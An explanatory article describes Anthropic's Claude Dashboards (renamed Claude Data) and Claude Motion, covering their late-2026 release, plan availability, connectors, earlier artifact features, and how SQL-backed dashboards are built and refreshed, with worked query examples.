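# Claude Dashboards and Claude Motion: Anthropic's tools for live dashboards and animations

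## What are Claude Dashboards and Claude Motion?

Claude Dashboards and Claude Motion are two tools inside Claude, the AI assistant made by the American company Anthropic. Anthropic released both on 8 October 2026 as betas, test versions open to customers. With Claude Dashboards, a user connects Claude to a company's data and asks a question in ordinary language. Claude then creates a page of charts and key figures and updates it as the data changes. Claude Motion turns a report, a chart or a product walkthrough into a short animation. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic took Dashboards out of beta and renamed it Claude Data, while Motion kept its name and stayed in beta.

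### The release of 8 October

*Build live dashboards and animate explainers with Claude* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, illustrates Dashboards with the question of how this week's signups compare with last month's. When a manager types that question into Claude, it fetches the figures from the company's database, draws the charts and puts them on one page. The manager can click a number to see the database query that produced it, and each chart shows when it was last refreshed. A picture in the announcement shows a dashboard for a year of rides from a bike-share service, with trip totals and charts of rides per day and by hour. The data can also come from a business application. Anthropic's example is a dashboard of opportunities, the deals a company hopes to close, which are recorded in the sales software Salesforce.

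Anthropic's first example for Motion is turning a quarterly report into a 30-second explainer for a company-wide meeting. The user types /motion in the message box to bring up the tool, asks for the animation, and watches the draft. They can then change a word or the timing in the editor, or ask Claude to do it, and download the result as an MP4 video. Claude writes the animation as code instead of using a video generation model, so individual words and numbers stay editable. Anthropic also suggests using Motion to animate a chart for a board presentation or to show new customers around a product.

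Dashboards needs a connection to live data, and somebody has to set it up and decide what data it can access, whereas Motion can start from a prompt alone. Users can inspect the query behind each figure in a dashboard and the code behind each movement in an animation. Anthropic describes what Claude makes as a first version and leaves the user to decide what others see.

### Why a simple question needed a ticket

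A dashboard is a page of charts and key figures drawn from one or more data sources. Companies have used dashboards for decades, and the hard part is getting the right data onto them.

Most of that data sits in a data warehouse, a central database that holds a company's records for analysis. Anthropic's *Answer data questions*, a guide to a related tool for the workplace chat program Slack, gives Snowflake and Google's BigQuery as examples. A warehouse is separate from the systems that run the business day to day. It stores copies of orders, payments, customer accounts and support requests in tables, often hundreds of them.

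To get an answer out of these tables, someone writes a query in SQL, the standard language for asking questions of a database. A query that counts signups by week might look like this:

```sql
SELECT date_trunc('week', created_at) AS week,
       COUNT(*) AS signups
FROM users
WHERE created_at >= '2026-09-01'
GROUP BY week
ORDER BY week;
```

This query takes the table of users, keeps those who joined on or after 1 September, groups them by week and counts each group. Learning the data takes longer than learning the grammar, which takes an afternoon. Whoever writes the query has to know that signups are in a table called "users", that "created_at" holds the time of signup, and whether to count the company's own test accounts. To compare a week with a month, they also have to convert the month's total to a weekly average.

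Many employees don't know SQL or the data warehouse's tables, and some have no login to the warehouse. They file a ticket with the data team, and an analyst writes the query when the ticket reaches the front of the queue. Anthropic based its case for Dashboards on this problem, arguing that a question about company data usually requires a ticket or some SQL, so people wait or give up on asking.

For questions that come up every week, most large companies already have business intelligence (BI) software, such as Power BI, Tableau or Looker, which a data team uses to build and manage reports. The team decides once what counts as revenue or an active customer and builds the report, which hundreds of colleagues can then open without writing SQL. Requests to the data team pile up for everything else, such as follow-up questions, unusual regional breakdowns and numbers someone needs before a meeting.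 Anthropic recommends Dashboards for quick, exploratory questions like these, and users can send a dashboard to a specialised analytics program when a question needs deeper work.

### Connectors, MCP and artifacts

Claude reaches a warehouse, or a program such as Salesforce, through a connector, which is a link that lets Claude read from an outside service and sometimes act in it. Reading matters most for a dashboard. Anthropic's *Your favorite work tools are now interactive connectors inside Claude* (2026), a January announcement, also describes Claude updating project timelines in the planning tool Asana and drafting and sending Slack messages.

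Anthropic builds these connectors on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that it introduced in 2024, as Dataconomy reported. The standard defines how AI applications and outside services communicate. The maker of a service writes a small program, called an MCP server, that lists the operations it offers, such as running a query or fetching a record, and carries them out on request. Any AI application that supports the standard can then use it. Connecting ten assistants to a hundred services this way takes 110 programs, one for each assistant and each service, instead of a thousand separate links. Anthropic's marketplace now lists more than 9,000 connectors and plugins, according to a company text of 10 November reposted in Releasebot's *Claude Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a feed of product announcements. Outside developers wrote some of them, so a buyer can infer little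 about quality from the number.

According to Anthropic's developer guide *Get started building with Claude.ai*, the connector directory is open to every plan, and free users can add one custom connector. A free user can therefore link Claude to an outside service and ask about what is in it, but a maintained dashboard that refreshes requires a paid plan.

Dashboards and animations are both artifacts, Anthropic's term for things Claude makes that a user can open, edit and share apart from the chat, such as documents and slide decks. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), documents, decks and designs became available in every Claude conversation on 16 September. By 8 October, users had made more than 45 million of them, by Anthropic's count. That figure doesn't measure how many were opened again, but it helps explain why Anthropic kept adding kinds of artifact so quickly, with dashboards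 and animations in October and spreadsheets and whiteboards in November.

Because dashboards and animations are artifacts, administrators turn them on or off on the same settings page as documents and decks. General changes to artifacts can also apply to them. On 24 November, for example, Anthropic announced a way to turn artifacts into Mac and Windows apps, so that people can open the ones they use daily like any other program (*Articles*, 2026).

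### Who could use the tools at launch

Anthropic offers Claude on a free plan, on Pro and Max plans for individuals, and on Team and Enterprise plans for organisations. At launch, Dashboards was in beta on all four paid plans (TestingCatalog, *Claude launches Dashboards and Motion in beta*, 2026), while Motion was in beta only on Team and Enterprise. *Claude can now turn your boring data into live dashboards and animations* (Gangwar, 2026) noted that Anthropic had not said whether either tool would come to free users, and the November announcement did not change this.

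The Enterprise plan included both tools, but TestingCatalog reported that they were off by default and that an administrator had to activate them on the "Artifacts" page under "Organization settings". *Claude Dashboards und Motion*, a German guide to the release (Cornelißen, 2026), described the same arrangement. It added that documents, slides and designs, which left beta on the same day, would by contrast switch on automatically in Enterprise organisations on 15 October.

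The caution makes sense for Dashboards because a dashboard tool connected to a data warehouse can reach customer and employee records, while a slide deck contains only what someone put into it. Cornelißen advised companies to create a separate database role for the connector before anyone builds a chart, with read access only to the parts of the warehouse meant for analysis.

### From Claude Dashboards to Claude Data

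The Dashboards beta lasted 33 days. On 10 November, Anthropic made the tool generally available and changed its name. In *Claude Whiteboards, Claude Sheets, and Claude Data* (2026), Anthropic explained that companies do more with their data than look at dashboards, and that the product had expanded to support those other uses.

Claude Data adds "data stories", which are written accounts of what the metrics show, and narrated videos. It drafts both for the user to review before sharing. It also applies a company's own design system (its set colours, fonts and layouts) and keeps a history of edits, so a team can see who changed a dashboard and go back to an earlier version. Data teams can use certified queries to approve the standard definition of a metric, and live sharing lets colleagues see up-to-date numbers without access to the underlying connector.

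Certified queries and live sharing are still in beta, which considerably limits what "generally available" covers. A company needs both features to give its whole sales team a dashboard with one agreed definition of revenue. The stable part is the core that existed in October, which lets users connect a source, ask a question and get a dashboard.

The narrated videos overlap with Motion. Claude Data is available on every paid plan and Motion is not, so a Pro subscriber can now make a short video with Claude, but only from metrics. Anthropic presents the two products separately and does not explain how they relate.

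The default settings changed along with the name. Claude Data is on from the start on Team plans. On Enterprise plans, Anthropic set it to turn on by default on 19 November, and administrators can change the setting at any time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Adds Shared Team Tools as Claude Data Leaves Beta* (2026) reported the same date as scheduled. Anthropic's list of announcements up to 2 December shows neither a postponement nor a separate confirmation. If the change went ahead as planned, employees at Enterprise companies that never changed the setting have had access since 19 November, whereas in October they needed an administrator to turn the tool on. Turning it on does not by itself expose any data, because Claude Data needs a connector to a warehouse, a sales system or a similar source before it can show anything. A company whose staff have already connected such sources for other purposes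 has more reason to check the setting.

| Plan | Claude Dashboards, from 8 October | Claude Data, from 10 November | Claude Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | No | No | No |
| Pro and Max | Beta | Generally available | No |
| Team | Beta | Generally available, on by default | Beta |
| Enterprise | Beta, off by default | Generally available, on by default from 19 November | Beta, off by default at launch |

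Anthropic's November notes also mention a plan called Ultra, in connection with a different feature. "All paid plans" should include Ultra, although Anthropic does not name it when writing about Claude Data.

Anthropic's latest direct statement about Motion is from 10 November, when it listed "Claude Motion (beta)" in a text accompanying the Claude Data release. No later announcement, up to 2 December, has Motion in its title. The official release notes omit the launches of Dashboards, Motion and Claude Data, so a missing entry there isn't evidence either way. Motion was very probably still in beta in early December and available only on Team and Enterprise plans.

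### Price, usage limits and regions

Anthropic gave no separate price for Claude Data in its November announcement, which Releasebot carries in full. The tool therefore seems to come with the subscription, and work in it seems to count toward the subscription's ordinary allowance. Anthropic mentioned weekly usage limits on Pro and on standard Team seats in a 9 November note on a new model.

A better clue comes from Claude Meetings, a tool for video calls that Anthropic launched two days after Claude Data. During its beta, answers in a call are free unless they use a connected tool, in which case they count toward the plan's usage. Artifacts that Claude makes in a call are free until 10 February 2027, a offer that would be pointless if artifacts were always free. So building a dashboard through a connector most likely uses allowance for both the connected data and the artifact. Anthropic does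 not specify in the announcement how much it uses or whether automatic refreshes count, which would matter to a company with fifty dashboards that refresh every hour. Enterprise administrators can set spending limits, according to EconoTimes.

Users may also get a separate bill from their data warehouse, since warehouses such as BigQuery and Snowflake charge for the computing that queries use, regardless of what sends them. In the beta, a dashboard reloaded its data each time someone opened it. Claude Data can instead keep a saved copy and refresh each dashboard on its own schedule. Anthropic presents this as a way to make dashboards faster, but it should also reduce the number of paid queries for a popular dashboard.

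The November announcement mentions no regional restrictions. Five days earlier, when Anthropic launched Personal Finance, which links bank accounts to Claude, it said the feature was available only in the United States. Since Anthropic states such limits when they exist, Claude Data is probably available wherever it sells its paid plans.

Cornelißen observed that the October announcement leaves open where Anthropic processes the data that Claude queries and how long it keeps the results. He also noted that Anthropic offers a data processing agreement, the contract that European law requires when one company handles personal data on another's behalf, for Team, Enterprise and its developer interface, but not for Pro or Max. An employee with a private Pro subscription can technically connect a company data warehouse to Claude Data, but Cornelißen thinks nobody should do so.

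## What could Claude already do with charts and graphics before October 2026?

Before October 2026, Claude could already draw charts, build dashboards that reloaded their data, and export animations as video files. These abilities were in different parts of the product, and users had to know which part did what. Anthropic spent the summer bringing them together.

### Artifacts and charts in the chat

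The oldest of these features is the artifact, which Anthropic introduced in June 2024. Claude wrote the code for a web page or a small program and showed the working result in a panel beside the chat. Artifacts began as an experimental feature, but Smith (2024) noted in *Claude Artifacts* that by October of that year Anthropic had built them into Claude's website. Users could publish an artifact without arranging web hosting. Smith made every example in the article by prompting, without editing the code.

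An early artifact could be a dashboard with charts and filters, but Claude wrote the numbers into the page from data the user had pasted into the conversation or uploaded as a file. When the figures changed, the user had to supply new ones and ask again. Claude for Excel, an add-in for Microsoft's spreadsheet program, had a similar limit. It gained support for charts and pivot tables in November 2025, but Claude worked from the workbook the user had open.

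On 12 March 2026, Anthropic added charts and diagrams to Claude's replies. They were on by default on every plan, and Claude decided when a drawing would help, though users could also ask for one. Anthropic's *Claude now creates interactive charts, diagrams and visualizations* gives as examples a compound interest curve that the reader can adjust and a periodic table with details behind each element. The drawings were there to aid the conversation, and they changed or disappeared as it moved on. Users still needed an artifact to keep a chart or send it to a colleague.

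Two weeks later, Anthropic brought interactive apps to Claude on phones, which let connected outside programs display live charts in the chat. Those charts used current data, but each belonged to the program that supplied it.

### Claude Design and its animation template

Claude Design, which Anthropic launched on 17 April 2026, makes visual documents such as slide decks, one-page summaries and clickable prototypes of apps. Glennon, in *Claude Just Got a Visual Side*, warned staff and students at Syracuse University that it isn't an image generator and doesn't produce photographs or artwork. The user describes a document, Claude builds it on a canvas, and the user refines it by chatting with Claude, commenting on a particular element or editing the canvas directly. A company can also load its design system into Claude Design.

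At launch, users could start from a written prompt, images and Office files, a company's code or elements captured from its website, according to Anthropic, but not from a database. A sample prompt in Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Design* is for a dashboard of monthly revenue with filters for region and product line. To show real revenue in that dashboard on the original site, users had to upload the figures, which were then only as current as the file.

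Claude Design also had an animation template, the closest thing Anthropic offered to Claude Motion. GoTranscript's *Create Motion Graphics with Claude Design AI (Full Transcript)* transcribes a video tutorial in which the presenter, Kevin, makes a title animation for an invented cookie company. He gets a clean first version from a prompt, then asks for a slight upward movement as the title fades in, and later for falling chocolate chips and a subtle shadow.

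In his second, more demanding example, Kevin has already filmed himself talking and wants graphics to match. He uploads a logo, a photograph of a cookie and an SRT file, which is a subtitle file that holds each line of speech with its start and end time. Claude produces charts, icons and process diagrams that appear in time with the narration. Kevin exports the result as an MP4 and lays it under his footage in a video editing program. Claude left the logo out in one place, which Kevin didn't fix, though he said he could have kept prompting until it appeared. The tutorial shows that the template worked, but two examples from an enthusiastic presenter aren't enough to determine how often it failed.

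Video export seems to have been added after the launch, since Anthropic's April list of export formats included Canva, PDF, PowerPoint and HTML but not MP4. Animations were an established use of Claude Design by 24 July, when Parrott (2026) listed them alongside prototypes and slide decks in *How the product designer who built Claude Design uses it*. Claude Design was available on the Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise plans at the time of Kevin's recording, so individual subscribers could export animations before Motion existed.

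### Dashboards that reloaded their data

Claude's first self-updating dashboards came from Claude Cowork. Anthropic had released Cowork in January 2026 as a part of the desktop app for longer tasks, where Claude could open the user's files and use connectors. In late April, Anthropic added live artifacts to Cowork. *Claude Live Artifacts*, an online tutorial, places the release between a LinkedIn announcement on 21 April and a help page on 28 April. A live artifact was an interactive page that stayed available after the chat closed. *Stop Asking Claude for (Only) Text. Build This Instead*, published by Artificial Corner in May, explained that the page fetched data from outside sources each time someone opened it.

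That removed the main limit of the 2024 artifact. A sales manager could build a page once and find current figures on it the next morning. Sharing was more limited than for other artifacts, because people could not share a live artifact outside their organisation and each viewer needed their own access to the data behind it.

Since February, Cowork users who wanted a fresh report instead of a page had been able to schedule a recurring task, such as having Claude write a new summary every Monday. From July, these tasks could run with no device switched on.

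Checking the contents of such a page was harder. The meeting-recorder company tl;dv built a dashboard from nine recorded sales calls and scored every line against an answer key. Its *Claude Dashboards and Live Artifacts* recommends the result for a one-off look at a sales pipeline, but is less favourable about using it for a view that has to stay current or for a user who needs to know exactly what went into it. The company sells a product that feeds such dashboards, so it had little reason to stress their faults. Nine calls are a small test, though, and recorded speech is harder to summarise than rows in a database.

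In June 2026, Anthropic added artifacts to Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Claude Code could then build a page from a company's code and connectors and the work done so far in the session. Anthropic's *Claude Code now supports artifacts* describes an engineer who starts investigating a fault before the morning meeting. Claude reads the logs and publishes a page with a timeline, the suspect code changes and a chart of the error rate. It publishes two newer versions at the same link before the meeting begins, and colleagues with the page open see each one as it arrives.

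The page in that example stays current only while Claude is working on it, because nothing publishes new versions after the session stops. The feature therefore suited tracking an incident or a software release better than a weekly sales figure. It was in beta for Team and Enterprise plans, and only signed-in members of the organisation could view the pages.

Salesforce in Claude followed on 15 September. This plugin, an add-on that bundles connections and instructions, gave Claude access to a salesperson's accounts and deals, along with 37 ready-made skills, which are saved instructions for repeatable tasks. Claude could use Salesforce data to create a pipeline dashboard, a page showing open deals and how far each has progressed. The plugin was in beta for paid plans, and only for organisations that Salesforce approved through a sign-up, so a marketing or finance team had little use for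 it.

### How Anthropic merged the features

By summer, someone who asked Claude for a dashboard could get a drawing in the chat, an ordinary artifact, a design, a live artifact or a Claude Code page, depending on where they asked. On 7 July, Anthropic put the artifacts from chat and Cowork in one place. From 19 August, new artifacts made in Cowork worked like any other artifacts.

According to Anthropic's *Use live artifacts in Claude Cowork*, people can still open and share older live artifacts but can no longer edit them in place. To change one, the owner has to republish it as a new artifact, which takes a couple of clicks in the "Share" menu. Colleagues' existing links then lead to the new version. An organisation keeps using live artifacts, however, if it manages its own encryption keys, has an agreement that Anthropic retains none of its data, or uses the configuration for American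 health privacy law.

The larger change came on 16 September, when Anthropic began merging Cowork into ordinary chat and made Claude Docs, Claude Slides and Claude Design available in any conversation. After the merger, a table that Vonk had published six weeks earlier to help readers choose between three of Anthropic's environments was obsolete (Vonk, 2026, *Cowork and chat become one Claude*). Claude now works out whether a request calls for an answer, a document, a presentation or an hour-long job. The rollout was gradual, so two accounts on the same plan could get the change on different days.

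Docs and Slides gave written documents and presentations their own starting points, with editors suited to each. Dashboards and animations had no equivalent yet, but users could ask for them in a conversation, and Claude would build them as general artifacts or designs.

Anthropic's figure of more than 45 million documents, decks and designs covers the 22 days from this release to 8 October, an average of about two million a day. The daily number was probably higher towards the end, as the rollout reached more accounts. The figure is good evidence that many people came across the feature, but weaker evidence that they wanted it, because Claude now chooses the format for many requests, and a user who expected a paragraph may have received a document. Anthropic did not give the number of users, split the total between the three kinds, or say whether a discarded first attempt counts. It also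 published no figure for the weeks before, so outsiders cannot calculate the growth.

It is also unclear which users made them. Anthropic now states in its release notes for 16 September that all three tools were on every plan, including Free. But Vonk, writing nine days after the release, listed the tools for paid plans only, and Anthropic presented free access as news on 8 October. Vonk's version fits that announcement better. If Vonk is right, paying customers made most of the 45 million.

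### The closure of the Claude Design site

Claude Design began on its own website, claude.ai/design, which closes on 14 December 2026. Cornelißen says the site is closing because Design has worked in every conversation since September and Anthropic does not want to maintain two versions. The tool will continue, but not everything on the old site will carry over.

| On the old site | What happens to it |
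|---|---|
| Design systems | Users can move them to Claude, and one move covers the whole organisation |
| Projects | Users on paid plans can move them once the option reaches their account |
| Chats and comments | They cannot move |
| Public links to projects | They stop working |

In October, the official guide offered no way to move Claude Design projects and said they would be deleted after the closing date. html.to.design's *How to export Claude Design projects to Figma before the migration deadline* therefore told readers to download their projects as ZIP files, one at a time because Anthropic had no bulk download. The company sells a plugin that imports those files into the design program Figma, so the advice served its business, but it was sound at the time. By November, Anthropic's *Move from standalone Claude Design to Claude* said that the ability to move projects was gradually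 rolling out to paid plans.

The same guide says the old site will be read-only after 14 December, which suggests that projects left there will remain visible for a while. It also says chats and comments will be kept there only until the site closes, so anyone who needs the reasoning behind a design should copy it before then. A ZIP download is still sensible for users who have not yet received the option to move.

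When a design system is moved, it becomes visible to everyone in the organisation if it is published and not private, which matters to a company with an unannounced brand. Claude doesn't move empty systems or those made from a built-in starter theme, even if someone has edited them. After the move, people can't yet edit a system by hand on its own page and have to ask Claude to make changes.

Administrators on Enterprise plans also have to turn on the setting for design systems, which is off by default, before users can move anything. Anthropic's *Claude Design admin guide for Team and Enterprise plans* warns about retention periods, after which a company automatically deletes old material. If the period covers artifacts, Claude can permanently delete a moved project that nobody opens during that time.

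People who made animations on the old site may also lose the ability to export them directly as video. Anthropic's current list of export formats for Claude Design includes ZIP, PDF, PowerPoint, Google Slides and HTML, but not MP4. If the list is complete, Pro and Max subscribers will have no direct way to turn a design into a video file after 14 December, since their plans don't include Motion.

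### What the October tools added

In its October announcement, Anthropic said that Claude "could already help with parts of this". Pages of charts that reload their data and animations that end up as MP4 files both already existed.

Claude Dashboards added a dedicated type of artifact with a visible query for each chart. A live artifact could already display a revenue figure that was correct that morning, but a finance manager couldn't click on a query to check whether the figure left out refunds.

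Anthropic added a dedicated type for animations, with its own editor. Claude Design already allowed direct changes to text and layout, so the clearest gain is control over timing. Kevin adjusted the movement of his title by describing what he wanted and waiting for another version. In Motion, a user can change the timing directly, for example to keep a number on screen for another second.

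## How does Claude turn a question into a live dashboard?

Claude builds a dashboard once by finding the relevant tables, writing the queries and laying out the page. The finished page then fetches new data each time it refreshes, probably by rerunning the saved queries without Claude interpreting the question again.

Anthropic documents the start and end of this process better than the middle. The table marks which steps Anthropic describes for dashboards and which are inferred from how its other artifacts and MCP connectors work.

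| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Connect | The user links a data source to Claude and signs in | Documented |
| Find the tables | Claude looks up which tables and columns exist | Inferred from the operations that connectors offer |
| Write the query | Claude writes it in SQL or another query language | Documented |
| Run the query | The connector passes it to the source and returns the result | Documented in outline; the details follow from MCP |
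| Choose the charts | Claude picks a form for each result | Documented in outline; Anthropic does not explain how Claude chooses |
| Write the page | Claude writes a web page with the charts in it | Inferred from artifacts in Claude Code, and consistent with outside tests |
| Save the artifact | The page goes into the user's "Artifacts" tab, private at first | Documented |
| Refresh | The page gets new data and each chart shows a new refresh time | Documented in outline; some triggers are inferred |

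### Connecting a source

The simplest way to start is to ask for a dashboard in a chat. According to Anthropic's help page *What are artifacts and how do I use them?*, users can also choose the Data template under "Output" in the message box or in the "Artifacts" tab. The "Cloud code execution and file creation" setting must be on first. The help page gives 20 November as the date the Data template turns on by default for Enterprise plans, a day later than the announcement. Organisations whose owner had already saved a setting are exempt.

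Next, Claude needs access to data. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, dashboards work with Amazon Redshift, BigQuery, ClickHouse, Databricks and Snowflake, as well as the user's other connectors. If the source is in Anthropic's connector directory, the user turns the connector on and signs in.

The sign-in normally uses OAuth, a standard that lets people give one program access to another without sharing a password. The user signs in on the service's own page, and the service gives Claude a token, a digital key with limited powers. Companies can also set up sign-in centrally so that employees skip the consent step, according to Anthropic's *Claude.ai Documentation*.

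A warehouse often takes more preparation. Anthropic's *Connect Snowflake* gives the steps for Claude Tag, the company's tool for using Claude in Slack. An administrator creates a Snowflake user for Claude with the kind of restricted, read-only role that Cornelißen recommends, and generates an access token. These are not the exact steps for a dashboard, because Claude Tag connects to Snowflake differently from the personal connectors that people use in Claude. But a dashboard still needs someone who knows the warehouse to decide which parts of it Claude may read.

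### From the question to a query

Once connected, Claude has to find out what the source contains. An MCP server offers operations called tools, and those of a typical analytics connector suggest how the search works. Anthropic's *Tableau* (2026), a page in the connector directory, includes tools for listing data sources, getting the metadata of one source (a description of its fields) and querying it. Claude can call them in that order to see what exists, read the field names and get numbers.

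For a warehouse, the same search covers tables and columns. Anthropic's *Data*, the page for a plugin that does similar work, describes Claude exploring the schemas that define them and then querying the warehouse directly. The plugin also has a command that profiles a dataset by checking its shape and quality before use. Claude Data very likely does a similar search, though Anthropic doesn't say how many tables Claude examines or whether it looks at sample rows.

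Anthropic's own example, comparing this week's signups with last month's, shows how much Claude has to decide. Suppose a manager asks the question on Saturday 7 November 2026. The company had 4,340 signups in October and 650 from Monday to Friday of the current week. Those two totals support at least three answers:

- Compared with October's total, signups are down 85%, which is meaningless because a month is longer than a week.
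- October had an average of 980 signups per seven days, so the week is down 34%. That is also misleading, because the week isn't over.
- October averaged 140 signups a day over 31 days, and this week has averaged 130 a day over 5 days. The fall is 10 in 140, or about 7%.

The daily average is the fair comparison. If fewer people sign up at weekends, it still makes the current week look slightly better than it should, because that week so far contains only weekdays. A more specific question leaves Claude less to decide. For example, one of Anthropic's sample prompts for Claude Tag is a request for signup growth by week for the last quarter, which sets both the period and the interval.

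For the manager's question, Claude might write this query:

```sql
SELECT 'October' AS period,
       COUNT(*) AS signups,
       COUNT(*) / 31.0 AS per_day
FROM users
WHERE created_at >= '2026-10-01'
  AND created_at < '2026-11-01'

UNION ALL

SELECT 'This week',
       COUNT(*),
       COUNT(*) / 5.0
FROM users
WHERE created_at >= '2026-11-02'
  AND created_at < '2026-11-07';
```

The top half counts everyone who joined in October and divides by 31. The bottom half does the same for Monday to Friday and divides by 5. "UNION ALL" puts the two results in one table:

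| period | signups | per_day |
|---|---|---|
| October | 4,340 | 140 |
| This week | 650 | 130 |

Claude runs the query by sending its text to the connector's query tool. The MCP server passes it to the warehouse, which does the counting and returns the two rows. Only six values reach Claude, even though the company may have millions of user records. A query that lists individual customers would send Claude their records instead.

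### Building the page

Claude then decides how to present the result. Two averages suit a pair of bars, while a count for each day would suit a line. For the signup question, a dashboard might contain the figure "130 a day", the change of −7%, and this chart:

```text
Signups per day

October     ████████████████████████████  140
This week   ██████████████████████████    130

Last refreshed: 7 November, 09:00
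```

When the manager clicks on 130, the query appears. It shows that Claude counted rows in the "users" table, used "created_at" as the signup time, left out Saturday and divided by five. The manager can also see what the query lacks, such as a condition that removes test accounts. Instead of reading the SQL, the manager can ask Claude to explain the number. A visible query can still be wrong, which is one reason Claude Data lets data teams certify standard queries.

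The query above returns the two averages but not the −7%, so code in the page would have to calculate it. Claude could instead put the calculation in the SQL, where users could see it with a click. Anthropic promises to show the query behind any number, but it doesn't explain what users see when the page calculates a number from two others.

The page is almost certainly ordinary web code. *Building Claude Dashboards on Power BI Semantic Models* (Bakhshi, 2026) describes the result of a hands-on test in October as a web application. *What are Claude Dashboards?*, an article from Tabular Editor, which makes tools for Power BI developers, describes dashboards as live artifacts that use connectors to query data.

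According to Anthropic's guide to artifacts in Claude Code, each artifact is a single web page with no server of its own. It can get outside data only by calling connectors, and only the ones Claude declares when it publishes the page. If dashboards work the same way, a page built on Snowflake can't later start reading the user's email, even if the user has connected both to Claude.

The user also has to approve access. Before an artifact uses a connected app for the first time, Claude lists the apps and tools involved, and the user can switch off any tool on the list. The list is worth checking carefully because connectors can do more than a dashboard requires. Tableau's, for example, includes tools for deleting workbooks and data sources. Artifacts cannot use tools that require approval for each action.

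Claude saves the finished page in the "Artifacts" tab, where only its creator can see it until they share it. The user can reopen it from any conversation and ask for changes.

### Filters and other interactions

A dashboard from Claude can be interactive, but the user should ask for the interactions they want. Bakhshi advises against expecting everything that Power BI's charts do by default, and lists three things to request explicitly:

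- dropdown filters
- interactive charts
- charts that respond when the viewer selects something elsewhere on the page.

Bakhshi's finished dashboard of sales by region and month had filters for year, sales channel and region. The requests worked, although a few charts didn't behave as expected.

Anthropic describes the queries behind each chart and the refresh times as part of every dashboard, so users don't have to ask for them.

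Filters also depend on what the query returned. The manager can't filter signups by country using the two rows in the example, because they don't include countries. Claude has to add a country column to the query and count each country separately. The page can then filter the longer result in the browser or run a new query whenever someone makes a selection. Anthropic doesn't document which method Claude uses. Asking for filters in the original request is easiest, since adding one later can mean changing the query as well as the page.

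In the Claude Code guide, Anthropic suggests leaving out interactivity that nobody needs, because Claude has to write the code for it, which uses more of the plan's allowance. It also recommends asking Claude for a fallback message in any part of a page that needs a connector. Without that message, a viewer who hasn't connected the source sees an empty space with no explanation.

### Live queries and extracts

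A dashboard can get its data from live queries, which fetch it again from the source, or from a saved copy called an extract. Tabular Editor found that Claude Dashboards could use both.

With a live query, the manager who opens the signup dashboard on Monday sees the data in the warehouse at that moment. But the page has to wait for the answer, the warehouse has to be available, and each query may cost money. A dashboard that uses an extract opens faster and keeps working when the warehouse is down, but its numbers are only as recent as the last copy. Claude Data can refresh these copies on a schedule.

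Some copies never refresh on their own. When tl;dv built a dashboard from recorded sales calls, Claude said it had saved the numbers in files attached to the dashboard and that they wouldn't update with new calls. The company could ask Claude to rebuild the dashboard or set up a scheduled task to do so. A user who needs a dashboard to stay current should ask Claude whether it will, and check that the refresh time changes.

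Established reporting tools make the same compromise between speed and freshness. Google's Data Studio stores the results of each query. When a report repeats a query, Data Studio reuses the stored result until a set time has passed. Google Cloud's *Manage data freshness* gives a default of 15 minutes for Google Sheets and 12 hours for Google Analytics. Two people can therefore open a report an hour apart and see the same numbers even though the source has changed.

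Anthropic says an artifact can store up to 100 MB of data or 25,000 records by default, whichever it reaches first. It doesn't specify whether Claude Data's saved copies count toward this limit, but a dashboard rarely needs the raw tables. For example, ten years of daily signup totals take up about 3,650 rows, however many people signed up.

### What triggers a refresh

In practice, a dashboard is current as of its last refresh, although Anthropic promised in its launch announcement that Claude would keep it current "as the data changes". A data warehouse doesn't normally notify a web page when a new row arrives, so something has to start the query again.

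According to Anthropic's Claude Code guide, a page can fetch data when it loads, at set intervals while it is open, and when a viewer uses a refresh control. Anthropic added these connector calls to Claude Code's artifacts in mid-July, according to a weekly list of changes, so the pages no longer need a running session to get new data. Dashboards in the beta fetched data at least when they loaded, and Claude Data added scheduled refreshes. Users can also ask Claude to rebuild the page, but that is a new task and can change the queries.

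When someone reopens a Claude Code artifact that uses live queries, the page immediately shows the previous figures, which the browser has saved, and updates when new ones arrive. If dashboards do the same, a screenshot taken in the first few seconds could show yesterday's numbers.

A refresh reruns a query, so it only helps if the query asks for the right dates. The example above has fixed dates. If the manager opens the dashboard a week later, it will run successfully, show a new refresh time and still report on 2 to 6 November. To make "this week" move forward, Claude has to write the dates relative to the current day:

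```sql
WHERE created_at >= date_trunc('week', CURRENT_DATE)
  AND created_at < CURRENT_DATE
```

In a database where weeks begin on Monday, this covers every completed day of the current week. Claude also has to replace the 5 with the number of completed days and handle Mondays, when that number is zero and the division fails. The manager doesn't need to write any of this, but can click the number on the dashboard to see whether the query contains fixed dates.

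Text on the page can go out of date too. If Claude writes the headline "Signups are down 7%" as plain text, the headline will stay the same when the chart changes. The page can instead calculate the percentage from the latest data, but a sentence explaining why signups fell could still go out of date. Artifacts can also call Claude while someone is using them, so in principle a page could get new commentary with each visit. Anthropic counts that use toward the viewer's plan limits.

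### What the refresh time tells a viewer

A chart's refresh time shows when the dashboard last got a response from the source, not when the source last received new records.

Many companies copy data into their warehouse overnight. Suppose the copy on Friday night fails, so Friday's 130 signups are missing on Saturday morning. The query counts 520 signups, divides by five and gives 104 a day. The dashboard now shows a fall of 26% instead of 7%, and the refresh time is still 09:00 on Saturday. To catch this, the manager can ask Claude to add a second piece of information to the page, such as the time of the newest signup in the table.

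Each chart has its own refresh time, so two charts on a page may have been refreshed at different times. If the signup chart is from this morning and the advertising chart is from yesterday, a cost per signup calculated from them mixes two periods. A viewer can see the mismatch by comparing the refresh times, but may not think to.

### When the source changes its columns

Anthropic's help page on artifacts doesn't cover what happens to a dashboard after a data team renames columns, splits tables or changes how it records data, but much of it follows from how databases handle queries.

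If the team adds a column to the "users" table, the signup chart is unaffected, because its query doesn't use the new column. If the team renames "created_at" to "signed_up_at", the saved query fails. The warehouse returns a missing-column error, which the connector passes back. A page with live queries then has no new number to show, while a page with an extract may keep showing the old one. In that case, the main warning would be a refresh time that has stopped changing.

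For errors in artifacts generally, Anthropic provides a "Try fixing with Claude" button, which copies the error details into a message for the user to send to Claude. A renamed column should be one of the easier repairs, since Claude can look up the current column names and rewrite the query. Anthropic warns that a fix isn't guaranteed, and nothing in the help page suggests that Claude repairs a broken dashboard by itself.

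Changes that cause no error are more dangerous. A team might keep the name "created_at" but switch its times from New York time to London time. The query would still work, but a few hours of signups would move to a different day. Or the team might start keeping abandoned registrations in the same table, which would raise the count without any new customers. Refreshing the dashboard wouldn't reveal either change. Companies that build many dashboards directly on raw tables will need a way to tell the dashboards' owners about such changes, as they would with reports written by hand.

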